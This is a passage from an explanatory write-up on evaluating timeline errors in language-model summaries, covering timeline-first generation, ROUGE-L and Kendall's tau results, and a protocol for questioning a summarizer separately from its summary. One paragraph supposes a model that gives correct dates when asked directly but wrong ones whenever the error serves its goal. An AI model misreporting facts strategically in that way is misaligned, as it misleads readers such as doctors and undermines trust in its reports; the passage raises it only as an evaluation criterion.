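If timeline errors arise while models are writing, one remedy is to establish the timeline first. Lyu and colleagues' news system does something similar. It has the model give an event's date before writing the summary, which improved the dates slightly.

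Finger and colleagues applied the idea fully by supplying the whole chronology of Holy Week in advance. Their programs copied one Gospel's account of each event in turn instead of generating text with a language model, so the order always matched the chronology.

The chronology also made the text much closer to the human-written reference. A program without the chronology scored 0.206 on ROUGE-L, which rewards matching words in the same order, while a program that had it scored 0.813 even when it chose among the Gospels at random.

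These results show that a system can enforce an order, but not whether the order was right, because people supplied the chronology. Finger and colleagues also tested a chronology with missing events. When they removed half the events, ROUGE-L fell to 0.534, and the remaining events stayed in order. They didn't test a chronology with misplaced events, which they consider the more likely fault when a program builds the chronology.

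Suppose a model builds the invented patient's timeline and misdates the divorce to 2011. A summary that follows the timeline perfectly will put the divorce before the job loss and the second course of the drug. Kendall's tau is 1 when the evaluator compares the summary with the timeline, but 0.6 when the evaluator compares it with the file, because two of the ten pairs of events are reversed.

Building a timeline first is still useful, because an evaluator can check a list of dated episodes against the source much more easily than a paragraph.

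### Comparing a model's answers with its own summary

A direct way to separate reading failures from writing failures is to question the model about the source and compare its answers with its summary:

1. A person writes questions about the timeline and works out the correct answers from the source.
2. The model answers the questions with the source in front of it.
3. In a separate session, the same model summarizes the source.
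4. Someone who has seen only the summary answers the same questions.

| Model's answer from the source | Reader's answer from the summary | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The model lost the information in writing |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | The model misread the source or relied on expectations |
| Wrong | Right | The model reads this part of the source unreliably |
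| Right | Can't tell | The summary leaves the information out |
| Definite, though the source leaves it open | The same definite answer | The model resolved an unclear source |

The sessions need to be separate because a model that can see its summary may repeat the summary's mistakes in its answers. To tell whether a mistake comes from misreading the source or from expecting the usual order, the evaluator can use two versions of the source that differ only in the order of two events. For example, someone gets sick and then sees a doctor in the first version, but sees the doctor before getting sick in the second. If the model makes many more mistakes on the second version, it is probably relying on what usually happens.

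Guessing can distort the results. Suppose a model's summary misleads readers on 30 yes-or-no questions, and the model can work out only 12 of the answers from the source. If it guesses the other 18, it would get about nine of them right, for a total of 21. Its score would be 70%, although it could work out only 40% of the answers. Open questions, such as "When did the patient take the drug?", make lucky guesses much less likely.

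A harder problem is that asking "Was the patient taking the drug in 2011?" directs the model to notes from 2011, which a request for a summary does not. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can recover the fact, but not that it had done so when it wrote the summary. Asking for a complete timeline instead would reduce this problem but not remove it.

Existing evaluation methods contain most of the necessary parts. *LongSumEval* (2026) is a question-answering checker that allows "unanswerable" as an answer from the source. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) uses yes-or-no questions and calculates two scores. The first is the share of questions that have the same answer in the summary and the source. The second is the share that can be answered from the summary but not from the source, which directly measures the fourth explanation.

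In that second method, an evaluator model answers both sets of questions. This can detect a mismatch between the summary and the source, but it can't show whether the model that wrote the summary understood the timeline. Testing that requires asking the summarizer the questions about the source. A brief search found no study that had done this, but one may exist.

### What an error says about the model

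A summary that gives the wrong time is unfaithful, whatever caused the error. A doctor who reads "took the drug from 2009 to 2019" is equally misled whether the error came from misreading the file or from poor wording. The summary is still unfaithful if the source is unclear, because the model could have left out the date or reported it as unknown.

A continuity error alone is not evidence that the model meant to mislead anyone. These errors all exaggerate in the same direction because, by definition, they ignore a gap, which can only make a period look longer. Evidence of intent would have to be more specific, such as a model giving the correct dates when asked directly but the wrong ones whenever the mistake helped it achieve some goal. The studies of summaries described here didn't test for that.

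A single error does not show that a model is generally unable to reason about time. In the *ChronoSense* tests, telling GPT-4o to think step by step raised its score on simple date arithmetic from 0.55 to 0.99, so a test without that instruction would have badly underestimated its ability.

A correct summary is also limited evidence that a model can work out a timeline. If the patient's file contains the line "three courses: 2009, 2014 and 2018–19", the model can copy it.
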